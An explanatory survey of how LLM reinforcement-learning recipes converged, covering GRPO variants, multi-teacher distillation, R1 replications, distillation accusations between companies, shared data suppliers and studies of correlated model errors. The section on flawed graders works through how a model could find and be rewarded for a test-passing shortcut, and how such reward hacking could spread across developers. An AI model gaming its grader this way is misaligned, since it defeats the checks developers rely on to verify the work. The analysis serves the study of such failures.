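GRPO limits updates by clipping. For each token (a word or part of a word), training divides the new probability by the old one. Once this ratio passes a limit, commonly 1.2, training on that batch stops raising the probability of a token in a good answer. A token with a probability of 80% can therefore rise to 96%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. As a result, unusual reasoning steps, including useful ones, become common more slowly.

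DAPO, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced in 2025, raises the upper limit. At a limit of 1.28, a token's probability could rise from 1% to above 50% in as few as 16 updates, compared with 22 at a limit of 1.2. As *BFS-PO* (2026) summarises, DAPO also removes the KL penalty and deals with groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. Although Mistral stressed that it had built its training system from the ground up with its own models, it adopted the higher limit and DAPO's small penalty for answers close to the maximum length, removed the KL penalty and dropped those uninformative groups.

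Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right") removes two divisions from the original GRPO formula, including the one by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the model attempts two problems eight times each and solves one once and the other four times, GRPO gives the harder problem 66% as much weight as the other, measured by the total size of the advantages. Without the division, the harder problem gets 44% as much. The division therefore shifts some weight towards very hard problems and, by symmetry, very easy ones.

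The other division is by the length of each answer. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens does, so training does less to keep wrong answers short. Mistral and DAPO divide by the total length of all the answers instead.

MiniMax found that GRPO was clipping out rare tokens after their first update, so they contributed nothing to later updates on the same batch. MiniMax's variant, CISPO, keeps every token and caps its weight instead. Alibaba's variant, GSPO, computes the ratio for the whole answer rather than for each token. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the documentation for one of the later Qwen3 models credits GSPO with making that model's training stable and efficient.

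The reports disagree about CISPO. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) finds that CISPO can make training unstable because it doesn't drop tokens, and that dividing by length, which GRPO and CISPO both do, biases the objective and can lower performance. MiniMax still trained its next models with an adapted version of CISPO and a reward made up of several parts, as *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes.

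These variants are still best understood as adjustments to one method. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large-scale RL system for Google's TPU chips, gives a general objective in which the weight, the advantage and the averaging can vary, and obtains CISPO by specifying all three. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that GRPO's advantage is close to that of RLOO, another algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt. Mistral compared three ways of normalising the advantage, including no normalisation, and found no significant difference in test scores or in how fast the answers grew longer.

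The choice among GRPO, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and CISPO can decide whether an expensive training run succeeds or collapses, but it doesn't change what the model is rewarded for. A correct answer reached by bad reasoning earns the same reward under all four. If developers' models differ in what they have learned to do, the cause is more likely to be the training problems, the graders or the base model.

The KL penalty is a possible exception, because it affects how much of the starting model's behavior remains after training. Mistral dropped it, saying that the model moved far from its starting point anyway and that keeping a second copy for comparison took too much compute. Magistral Medium scored 86.8% on Mistral's version of IF-Eval before RL and 87.4% after, so removing the penalty didn't damage the model's ability to follow instructions, at least on that test.

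### Where preference training survives

RLVR has not replaced RLHF in most of these recipes, which still use preference data or learned reward models at some stage. R1-Zero used neither, but DeepSeek built R1 because R1-Zero had problems as an assistant.

Qwen3's last stage is the clearest example. Alibaba set up rewards for more than 20 kinds of task and used three types of grader:

- Rules scored things a program can check, such as whether an answer had the required format.
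- A language model compared some answers with a reference answer, which allowed for correct answers in unexpected forms.
- For open-ended requests, a reward model trained on human preference data gave each answer a score.

The last of these is the reward model from InstructGPT's recipe, still in use three years later. Moonshot's annotators ranked candidate answers to choose examples for SFT, so human preferences shaped the model before RL started. MiniMax-M1's reward came from rules or a reward model, depending on the task.

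To train MiMo-V2-Flash to be helpful and safe, Xiaomi replaced the learned reward model with a strong language model that graded each answer against a detailed rubric and a reference answer. People can still decide what goes into a rubric, but they no longer compare the answers one by one. Anthropic was already using written principles in 2022, when its "constitutional" training had a model compare answers against a list of principles and used the comparisons to train a reward model. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. Unlike the old one, which was a list of standalone principles, it includes the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants.

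Magistral comes closest to an exception. Its RL used no preference reward, and Mistral deliberately used only problems with checkable solutions. But Mistral applied this training to a chat model it had already finished, so here too RLVR was added to earlier post-training, whatever that included.

The evidence therefore suggests that developers added verifiable rewards to RLHF rather than replacing it. People do play a smaller part, however. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked the outputs. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek-V3 judged the pairs, and for MiMo-V2-Flash, a language model applied the rubric. "RLHF" has become a loose name for this kind of training, because much of the feedback no longer comes from humans.

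The distinction between a verifier and a reward model has also become less clear. Even in mathematics, Moonshot used a reward model to decide whether an answer matched the reference, since the same quantity can be written in many ways. Xiaomi combined programs with a language model to check answers in mathematics, coding and logic. Such a grader is harder to exploit than a model of human preferences because it has a correct answer to compare against, but it is still a model rather than a program. Two developers can therefore both report "verifiable rewards" and have graders with quite different weaknesses. If they used the same language model as a grader, however, their models could learn to exploit the same flaw.

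### Specialist teachers in 2026

By early 2026, developers using the staged recipe were finding that training a model on one skill often made it worse at another. To address this problem in MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi trained several specialists separately and then combined them, a procedure it named multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD).

After SFT, Xiaomi used RL to train separate models for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. These became teachers for a single student model. In the merging stage, the student writes an answer, and the teacher for that subject computes how probable it would have found each token. The advantage for a token is

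A = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 30%, the advantage is log 2, or about +0.69, and training makes that token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5% and the student 50%, the advantage is about −2.30. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, based on one final score, whereas MOPD calculates a separate one for each token. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own answers, so training corrects the mistakes it makes. By default, Xiaomi also added an ordinary verifier-based advantage to this teacher-based one.

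The merged model did at least as well as the best teacher on 8 of 12 tests. On AIME 2025 it scored 94.1%, against 93.9% for the mathematics teacher and 89.3% for the student before merging. But its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, and on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, it scored 45.4%, against 51.7% for the best teacher.

Within about ten months, other developers had used the idea in at least eight models besides Xiaomi's. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had listed three of them by June: DeepSeek-V4, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, a coding model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Two Korean companies followed, Upstage with *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) in July and Motif Technologies with *Motif 3* (2026) in August. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *Micius-Flash* (2026), both from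 November, describe versions of it. Nvidia used it again for Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026).

| Model | Teachers | What the student matches at each token |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | One for each domain, including safety | The teacher's probability for the token the student wrote |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | The teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
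| Solar Open 2 | Twelve | The teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Motif 3 | Seven | The teacher's probability for the token the student wrote |
| Beam | Two, one for agent tasks and one for alignment | The teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Micius-Flash | Four | The teacher's 32 likeliest tokens, with the rest lumped together |

Some developers removed the verifier from the merging stage. Motif switched off its graders so that their rewards couldn't enter the objective. Upstage argued that because RLVR had already shaped each specialist, the reward was implicit in the specialist's probabilities, and adding it again would be largely redundant. In both cases, checkable rewards reach the final model only through the specialists that teach it. A specialist that had learned to exploit a flaw in its grader could therefore pass that behavior on to the final model,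 even though no verifier is used at that stage.

MOPD also lets developers do preference training separately. Beam's developers trained one expert for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, and they could test each before merging them. Preference training therefore doesn't have to come first or last, a point on which *Tülu 3* and R1 had differed. Merging can still weaken older skills. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia used an earlier version of the student as an extra teacher to protect areas that none of the specialists covered.

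It isn't clear that so many developers needed MOPD. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites research in which well-tuned distillation on fixed answers, written in advance rather than by the student during training, matched MOPD, and simply combining the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* describes combining weights as less reliable for large language models, but it too cites work in which fixed answers recovered most of the gain, provided the specialists hadn't moved far from the student. If cheaper alternatives work about as well, the rapid spread of MOPD looks more like imitation than like eight teams independently finding the only good solution. Developers may also have chosen MOPD for convenience, since separate teams can work on separate specialists and a company can add a teacher without rebuilding everything else.

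### What the closed developers leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that publish their recipes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclose much less about the models that people use most. When Alibaba compared Qwen3 with other models, it could list the architecture and number of parameters of DeepSeek-R1 but not those of the closed models o1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders who don't know a model's size are even less likely to know which problems it was trained on, what graded its answers or how much of its training used human preferences.

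Outside analysts have tried to estimate how much RL the closed developers do. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, judged in June 2025 that AI companies were still spending little on RL compared with pretraining. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in the firm's *RL Environments and RL for Science* that increases in RL computing power were producing major gains in capability. They attributed OpenAI's progress over the previous 18 months to post-training and RL on a single base model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a similar account of o1, o3 and GPT-5, in which developers turned to RL as gains from scaling up pretraining stalled.

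These outside estimates indicate a direction more than they measure a share of computing power. If they are right, method convergence matters more. RLVR was only a short final step in *Tülu 3*, so a shared RLVR recipe could explain little of that model's behavior. It could explain much more about a model whose developer spent most of its new computing power on RL.

The open reports could make closed companies' methods look either more or less uniform than they are. They may overstate uniformity because open developers read and reuse one another's published work. Mistral could take DAPO's changes from a paper, and Upstage could read Xiaomi's report before merging its own specialists. A closed company might have settled on something else, such as rewards for individual reasoning steps, without outsiders knowing. The only available hint suggests similarity, since Lambert named an OpenAI model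 among those that merge specialists.

The reports may also understate how much the recipes share. A technical report is partly an advertisement, and a team gets more credit for a newly named algorithm than for using last year's with a different clipping limit. The reports also disclose much more about algorithms than about data. Alibaba says that Qwen3's reasoning stage used 3,995 problems and gives the criteria for choosing them, but the number alone doesn't show how many of them are also among Mistral's 38,000. Two recipes that look different in the reports could share a large part of their training problems.

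## How the method spread: publication, copied outputs and shared suppliers

Two training recipes can look different in technical reports but use the same problems, the same grader or the same model's answers. Developers came to train alike through several routes, which did not all spread the same things. Teams that publicly replicated DeepSeek-R1 used many different algorithms but nearly always the same family of starting models. Most of the largest developers had begun work on RLVR before anyone published a full recipe. Some have since been accused of training on a rival's outputs, and Elon Musk has admitted that xAI did so.

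### Open copies of R1

DeepSeek published R1's algorithm and reward rules but withheld its training data and settings. Outside teams began producing their own within weeks. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the results, and the table shows some of the projects it covers.

| Project | Team | Starting model | RL algorithm | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
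| TinyZero | UC Berkeley | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | PPO | Number and logic puzzles |
| SimpleRL | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | PPO | 8,000 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | StepFun | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | PPO | 129,000 |
| DAPO | ByteDance | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | DAPO | 17,000 |
| DeepScaleR | Agentica Project | A 1.5-billion Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs | GRPO | 40,000 |
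| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Xiaomi | Xiaomi's own base model, 7 billion | GRPO | 130,000 |

Some copies were very cheap. TinyZero cost less than $30 in computing power, and its model learned to correct its own mistakes, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Open-Reasoner-Zero appeared 29 days after R1, and Lambert calls it the first R1-style run on a base model with public data and code.

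Zhang and colleagues list 15 replications that used RLVR. All 15 reward correct final answers, and some add a reward for format or an adjustment for length. Together they use nine differently named algorithms, and three use plain PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. Yet 14 of the 15 started from a Qwen model or a descendant of one. Zhang and colleagues selected competitive projects, so the list is incomplete, but it suggests that R1's report did more to spread rewards for correct final answers than to spread GRPO.

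Other teams copied R1 by training models on its outputs. Open-R1, from the AI company Hugging Face, planned to rebuild the whole pipeline by fine-tuning a model on R1's written solutions, reproducing R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and then combining the two. The fine-tuning step took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 36.7% on AIME 2024, well short of the 55.5% that DeepSeek got from a Qwen model of the same size. Light-R1, with 32 billion parameters, scored 73.0%, against 72.6% for DeepSeek's equivalent. So the best of these teams reproduced the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, but not R1 itself.

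The imitation projects had even more in common than the RL ones. All eight in the survey fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and nearly all the long worked solutions came from R1. Their training problems overlapped too, because many of the datasets drew on NuminaMath, a public collection of math problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero took most of a 72,000-problem set from Open-R1's dataset, whose problems Hugging Face had taken from NuminaMath.

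All but one of these projects trained only on reasoning problems, mainly mathematics and code with some science and puzzles. They did not copy the training that made DeepSeek's R1 a pleasant assistant, which included 200,000 examples of writing, role-play and other general tasks.

The leading developers train their own base models, so their frontier models are not derived from Qwen. Qwen affects the frontier less directly, because much of what outsiders know about RLVR comes from experiments on this one family of models, and they could mistake a quirk of Qwen for a property of the method.

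### Training libraries

Few teams write their RL software from scratch. Lambert lists six public libraries, among them veRL, OpenRLHF and Hugging Face's TRL. The Chinese company Z.AI uses another, slime, for its GLM models. Teams that use the same library get the same algorithm, default settings and bugs, but they still choose their own problems and usually their own graders.

MiniMax found a bug of this kind while training M1. Running the model's last layer at low numerical precision made the generation and training software compute different probabilities for the same tokens, which made training unstable. The same fault in a popular library could disrupt many teams' runs at once, but instability is usually easy to notice. A less obvious flaw was that GRPO penalised long wrong answers too lightly. Teams copied this flaw with the formula until the Dr. GRPO paper pointed it out.

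Public libraries probably explain less about the closed developers. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) attributed GRPO's popularity in open projects to its lower memory use. They expected the big labs to keep using their own variants of PPO, which they said already differed materially from the public version.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models, and Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way. A company can also distill a competitor's model by buying ordinary access to it, saving its answers and training on them.

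Soon after R1's release, OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) by FDD, a Washington policy institute that favours a harder line on China. OpenAI repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a memo to a US congressional committee. The company said DeepSeek was now using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round its defences, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

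Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made similar accusations, attributing more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic later attributed another 151 million exchanges, from May to July 2026, to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

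These totals don't reliably show how much the copying helped. One of the open projects, s1K-1.1, fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 of R1's solutions and reached 56.7% on AIME 2024. So DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have helped a good deal if they were well chosen, and many of Alibaba's 151 million could have added little.

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A model trained on such text learns Claude's reconstruction of the reasoning, which may differ from how Claude reached the answer. Other prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which Anthropic took to mean that Claude was serving as a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Distillation usually leads developers to share training data. If Anthropic is right, it led them to share a grader as well, so any kind of answer that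 Claude overrates could have earned extra reward in DeepSeek's training.

The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported for China's Global Times that Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian is right that the practice isn't only Chinese. The news site Semafor reports that Musk, testifying in a lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. This is better evidence than a rival's accusation because the admission was against his own interest.

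It is harder to say how much the Chinese developers depend on copying. Helen Toner, who directs a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, argued that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training, but it can't reproduce a whole model. But five months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, named six Chinese developers and called distillation the core of their strategy.

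The agencies may know things that Toner didn't. But they argue from the scale of the campaigns, which shows how much effort went into them, not how much the resulting models gained. Their evidence on R1 is also weak. Most of the American models that they say DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 came out after R1's release in January 2025. One of them, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, but the agencies date the campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list makes more sense for later versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek could have trained the original R1 on answers from GPT-4o, but that was not a reasoning model, and OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users. Copied outputs may have improved R1's answers, but they are a less likely source of its reinforcement learning.

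A developer can also skip RLVR by training on the outputs of a model that has had it, which is a form of distillation. OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset from June 2025, contains 1.2 million examples with reasoning written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and Lambert notes that SFT on it was enough to make a strong reasoning model. Distillation can therefore make models similar even when their developers use different training methods.

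### Shared suppliers and shared tests

Developers also buy training material. An RL environment consists of a task for a model to practise, the tools for doing it and a grader. Someone has to write the tasks and the grading rules. Patel and AJ reported in June 2025 that labs were recruiting people with science doctorates to write hard questions and rubrics, and that Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake were doing a great deal of business finding them. Toner calls Mercor a major provider of training data to the leading US AI companies.

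A shared supplier could give several labs the same data and graders, which a published algorithm or library doesn't do. But it can also write separate tasks for each customer, and a lab that wants an advantage over its rivals has a reason to pay for that. Even then, the same experts may bring the same habits to every rubric.

In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor. The theft shows how one supplier's problem can affect several labs, although the failure was in security rather than grading. Toner thought much of the data could be used to train advanced models, so the theft could spread the same material more widely.

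Benchmarks mainly give developers a common aim. Nearly all the reports and replications above measure progress on the AIME, so each developer has an incentive to collect similar problems. DeepScaleR was trained on AIME problems from 1984 to 2023 and then tested on the 2024 exam. Testing on a later exam is fair, but several teams trained on the same earlier ones.

Developers can also use a benchmark as a grader. Patel and AJ argue that if a skill can be measured, reinforcement learning can improve it. Their example of a good measure is HealthBench, for which OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for answers to medical questions. OpenAI published HealthBench, so other developers could use its rubrics, or similar ones, as a reward. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Beren Millidge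 of the AI company Zyphra raised the possibility that models might become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment and still fall short elsewhere. Millidge thought this unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent.

### How a flawed grader could reach several developers

Suppose several developers train on a coding task whose tests miss an important case, and one model tries a shortcut that passes the tests in 1% of its answers. If it writes 16 answers each time the task comes up, it has a 15% chance of finding the shortcut the first time and a 96% chance of finding it within 20 times, even if training doesn't change how often it tries the shortcut. The flaw is especially dangerous if the task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, because the shortcut is then the only one of the 16 answers to earn a reward, and GRPO gives it an advantage of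 about +3.87, the highest possible in a group of that size.

Another developer's model might try the same shortcut in only 0.01% of its answers, and its chance of finding the shortcut over 20 passes would then be about 3%. So a shared flaw is most likely to become a shared failure when the models already behave alike, which makes common starting models and copied outputs more of a concern. The developers would also have to miss the problem, and Patel and AJ say that engineers often discover a bug in an environment only after the model has exploited it. But if one customer reports the bug, the supplier can fix it for every customer.

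Public training data could spread the same errors to many models. At least four sets of coding problems, SYNTHETIC-1, DeepCoder, Skywork-OR1 and Code-r1-12k, draw on an older collection called TACO. DeepCoder's team found flawed or missing tests in popular coding collections and removed the affected problems. Microsoft's KodCode has 484,000 problems with solutions and tests written by R1. If R1's tests miss a type of error, every model that trains on KodCode could be rewarded for making it.

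Graders can also be too strict. Bespoke Labs, which built a dataset from R1's solutions, kept only 25% of the mathematics examples when it checked them with rules, but 73% when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Either the rules rejected many correct answers or GPT-4o-mini accepted many wrong ones, and probably some of both. Four of the open projects in the survey used the same checking program, Hugging Face's Math Verify. If it failed to recognize some way of writing an answer, all four would lose the same correct solutions. That would mostly teach models to write answers in the form the checker accepts, a fairly harmless kind of convergence.

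One fault has demonstrably spread between projects. Light-R1's developers found that problems from MATH500, a common mathematics test, had leaked into several public training sets, including those of OpenThoughts, Open-R1 and Bespoke Labs. Models trained on these sets can all score too high on that test. The leak distorts the measurement of models rather than the reward they train on. Together with DeepCoder's findings, it shows that faulty material is in wide use, but not that models from several developers have learned the same exploit from it.

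### Copying or independent discovery

The open replications were acknowledged copies of R1. For the larger developers, the dates are evidence against copying in many cases. Kimi k1.5 appeared on the same day as R1 and used its own algorithm, and *Tülu 3* had described RLVR two months earlier. Lambert credits both the better base models of about 2024 and more stable RL software.

The replications provide a partial test of this explanation. Three of them got R1-style training to work with plain PPO, which OpenAI had published in 2017, so earlier teams already had a suitable algorithm. A model with only 3 billion parameters was enough for TinyZero's puzzles, so model size was not the obstacle either. The remaining explanations are better base models, better software, or the knowledge, after o1, that the effort would succeed. Xiaomi's experience supports the base-model explanation. According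 to Lambert's summary, Xiaomi found that the share of mathematics and code in a model's earlier training limits how much RL can improve it. But 14 of the 15 replications were built on Qwen, so the evidence may show only that Qwen was suited to this kind of training.

The evidence points to different explanations for different developers:

| Developer | Likeliest explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
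| DeepSeek, Moonshot | Separate work, with o1 as a common prompt | Same release date and different algorithms |
| Alibaba, Google | Work that began before R1's report | Both had reasoning models out in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Work already under way when R1 appeared | Only 35 days between R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| xAI | The same, with some copying of OpenAI's outputs | Only 28 days between R1 and Grok 3, and Musk's testimony |
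| Mistral, MiniMax | Adaptation of published methods | Both started from GRPO and modified it |
| Meta | Unclear | It released no reasoning model until 2026 and published no comparable recipe |

"Separate" here means only separate from R1, since every developer in the table could read OpenAI's o1 announcement, and some may have known more. Toner points out that a training secret may be only a sentence or two long, and that researchers often take such secrets with them when they change employers. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company built its technology. The closed American developers could have learned a great deal from one another in these ways, and neither release dates nor technical reports would show it.

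## Comparisons of released models: whether answers and errors became more alike

Comparing finished models partly gets around developers' secrecy about training. If models came to resemble one another through researchers changing employers, copied outputs or shared suppliers, their answers should show it. Researchers have put the same questions to dozens or hundreds of models and found a lot of agreement, including on wrong answers. But much of that agreement already existed among models from the RLHF period, and whether it is excessive depends on how alike unrelated models ought to be.

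### Shared wrong answers

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, uses multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It reports how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a percentage of the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If they chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 60% | 33% |
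| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than if they had chosen at random, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The differences between each model's ratings and a person's were correlated at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies.

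When two models both answered a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies did so on about 60% of the questions both missed. The researchers estimated from a regression that this would rise to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, the same rise in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6.

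The paper doesn't establish why accuracy has this effect. One plausible reason is that better models make fewer random mistakes, so the questions they still get wrong tend to have one especially convincing wrong option. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because when two models both give the right answer and the key is wrong, the leaderboard counts them as making the same mistake. Neither explanation requires the models to have been trained similarly.

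A few pairs agree too closely for such explanations. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of the HELM questions (roughly 3,000) and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of them. The researchers knew of no announced link between the two models. It is hard to see how this could happen unless one model derives from the other or both derive from a third.

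Shared errors matter most to people who use one model to check another. If a model and its checker both get the same 10 questions wrong, the checker will accept about six of the wrong answers at HELM's average rate, compared with three if the two chose wrong options at random. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models appeared more accurate than they were, particularly those from the same company as that model.

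The leaderboards consist largely of models from before RLVR became widespread, so these figures mostly describe how alike models were under RLHF. Comparisons with later models could mislead, because reasoning models are more accurate than their predecessors and, by the HELM pattern, would share more wrong answers even if RLVR itself had no effect.

### Forecasts and the outcome they share

A smaller study, Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), gives another baseline from about the same time. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both came out before o1. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini,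 and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

Because some of the events might have appeared in the models' training data, Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with near certainty. The average correlation barely changed, rising from 0.77 to 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single oracle with some noise, and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research.

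But the definition of error makes a high correlation almost inevitable, because every model's error includes the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters independently choose probabilities at random, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance of each error is 0.29, of which 0.04 comes from the forecast and 0.25 from the outcome. The two errors share only the outcome, so their correlation is 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than the correlation between GPT-4o's and Claude's errors.

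This means 0.77 doesn't measure how much the three models' forecasts had in common, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were independent, because the models weren't guessing at random. A better test would compare forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The human figures would also need to use the same questions and the same definition of error.

Spiro's other results are more informative. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They were furthest off on technology, as were Metaculus's human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. Across five subjects, the models' bias had a correlation of 0.87 with the humans', but five is a very small sample and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the correlation holds up, the models probably learned this shared bias from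 human-written text, before post-training began.

### How alike should unrelated models be?

The problem in the forecasting example was a baseline that ignored the outcome. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that every measure of this kind has a similar weakness. To say that models agree too much, a researcher must assume how much independent models would agree and select which models and questions to compare. Either the assumption or the selection can reverse the result. Garg also worked on *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier method.

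For example, suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions. Each gets 45 of the first 50 right but only 15 of the last 50, and within each half their mistakes are independent. They will both be right or both be wrong on about 70 questions. The table compares that 70 with three reasonable baselines.

| What the baseline allows for | Expected agreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's overall accuracy (60%) | 52 | 18 |
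| Accuracy and difficulty, with difficulty estimated from A and B | 70 | 0 |
| Accuracy and difficulty, with difficulty estimated from ten models | About 53 | About 17 |

A's and B's answers are the same in every row. The first row uses only accuracy, so the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. In the second row, the last 50 questions look hard because A and B both did badly on them, and that difficulty accounts for all the agreement. For the third row, suppose eight models from other developers each get 90% of both halves right. The last 50 questions no longer look especially hard, and A and B turn out to share a weakness.

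Jo and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on the two leaderboards from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates the probability that model j gets item i right as

P = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. The researchers subtracted each prediction from the model's response and looked for correlations in the differences. They treated each answer option as a separate item, which turned HELM's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items and let them account for wrong options that nearly every model is prone to choose.

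Adding the difficulty term greatly reduced the strong correlations between models and made some slightly negative. On HELM, most of the apparent monoculture disappeared.

The correlations also depended on which models were compared. When the researchers analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations among them looked like noise, although these models probably share much of their training. As the researchers added other companies' models, the correlations among OpenAI's reappeared. Similarly, 40 simple classifiers of one type, which the researchers had trained to predict people's incomes, looked unrelated until the comparison included other types. A comparison limited to similar models can therefore miss a monoculture, because questions that all the models fail simply look hard.

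Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline is flexible enough to explain it as independent. However much data is available, a researcher therefore has to decide in advance what counts as ordinary agreement. A baseline that includes a factor for shared training methods, for example, will absorb the effect that a study of RLVR is meant to measure.

Jo and colleagues advise choosing a varied set of models and questions, justifying several baselines by argument before looking at the results, and investigating when the baselines disagree. They did this for both the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards. On HELM, models differed almost entirely along one scale of overall ability, so they could not tell from the data whether the models were independent or uniform. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that roughly matched who had built the models and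 what they had built them from, but not overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated hiring by 20 firms. Each firm chose a language model at random, used it to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had picked applicants at random. This comparison can exaggerate the effect of shared errors, because firms that ranked applicants perfectly would all have interviewed the same people, leaving 75% without interviews.

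A company that uses one model to check another will miss an error that both make, whether it comes from shared training or a badly worded question, so the raw 60% on HELM is more useful to it than any figure corrected for the baseline. The correction is essential for attributing the agreement to a cause such as RLVR.

### Copies of one model and models from different developers

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) attribute shared errors to preference optimization. They had ten copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B bet against each other on two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, and the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%.

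The researchers then compared four small models, from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.AI. Errors were less correlated between different models (0.40 on average) than between copies of the same model (0.68), though the 0.40 includes any correlation caused by some questions being harder than others.

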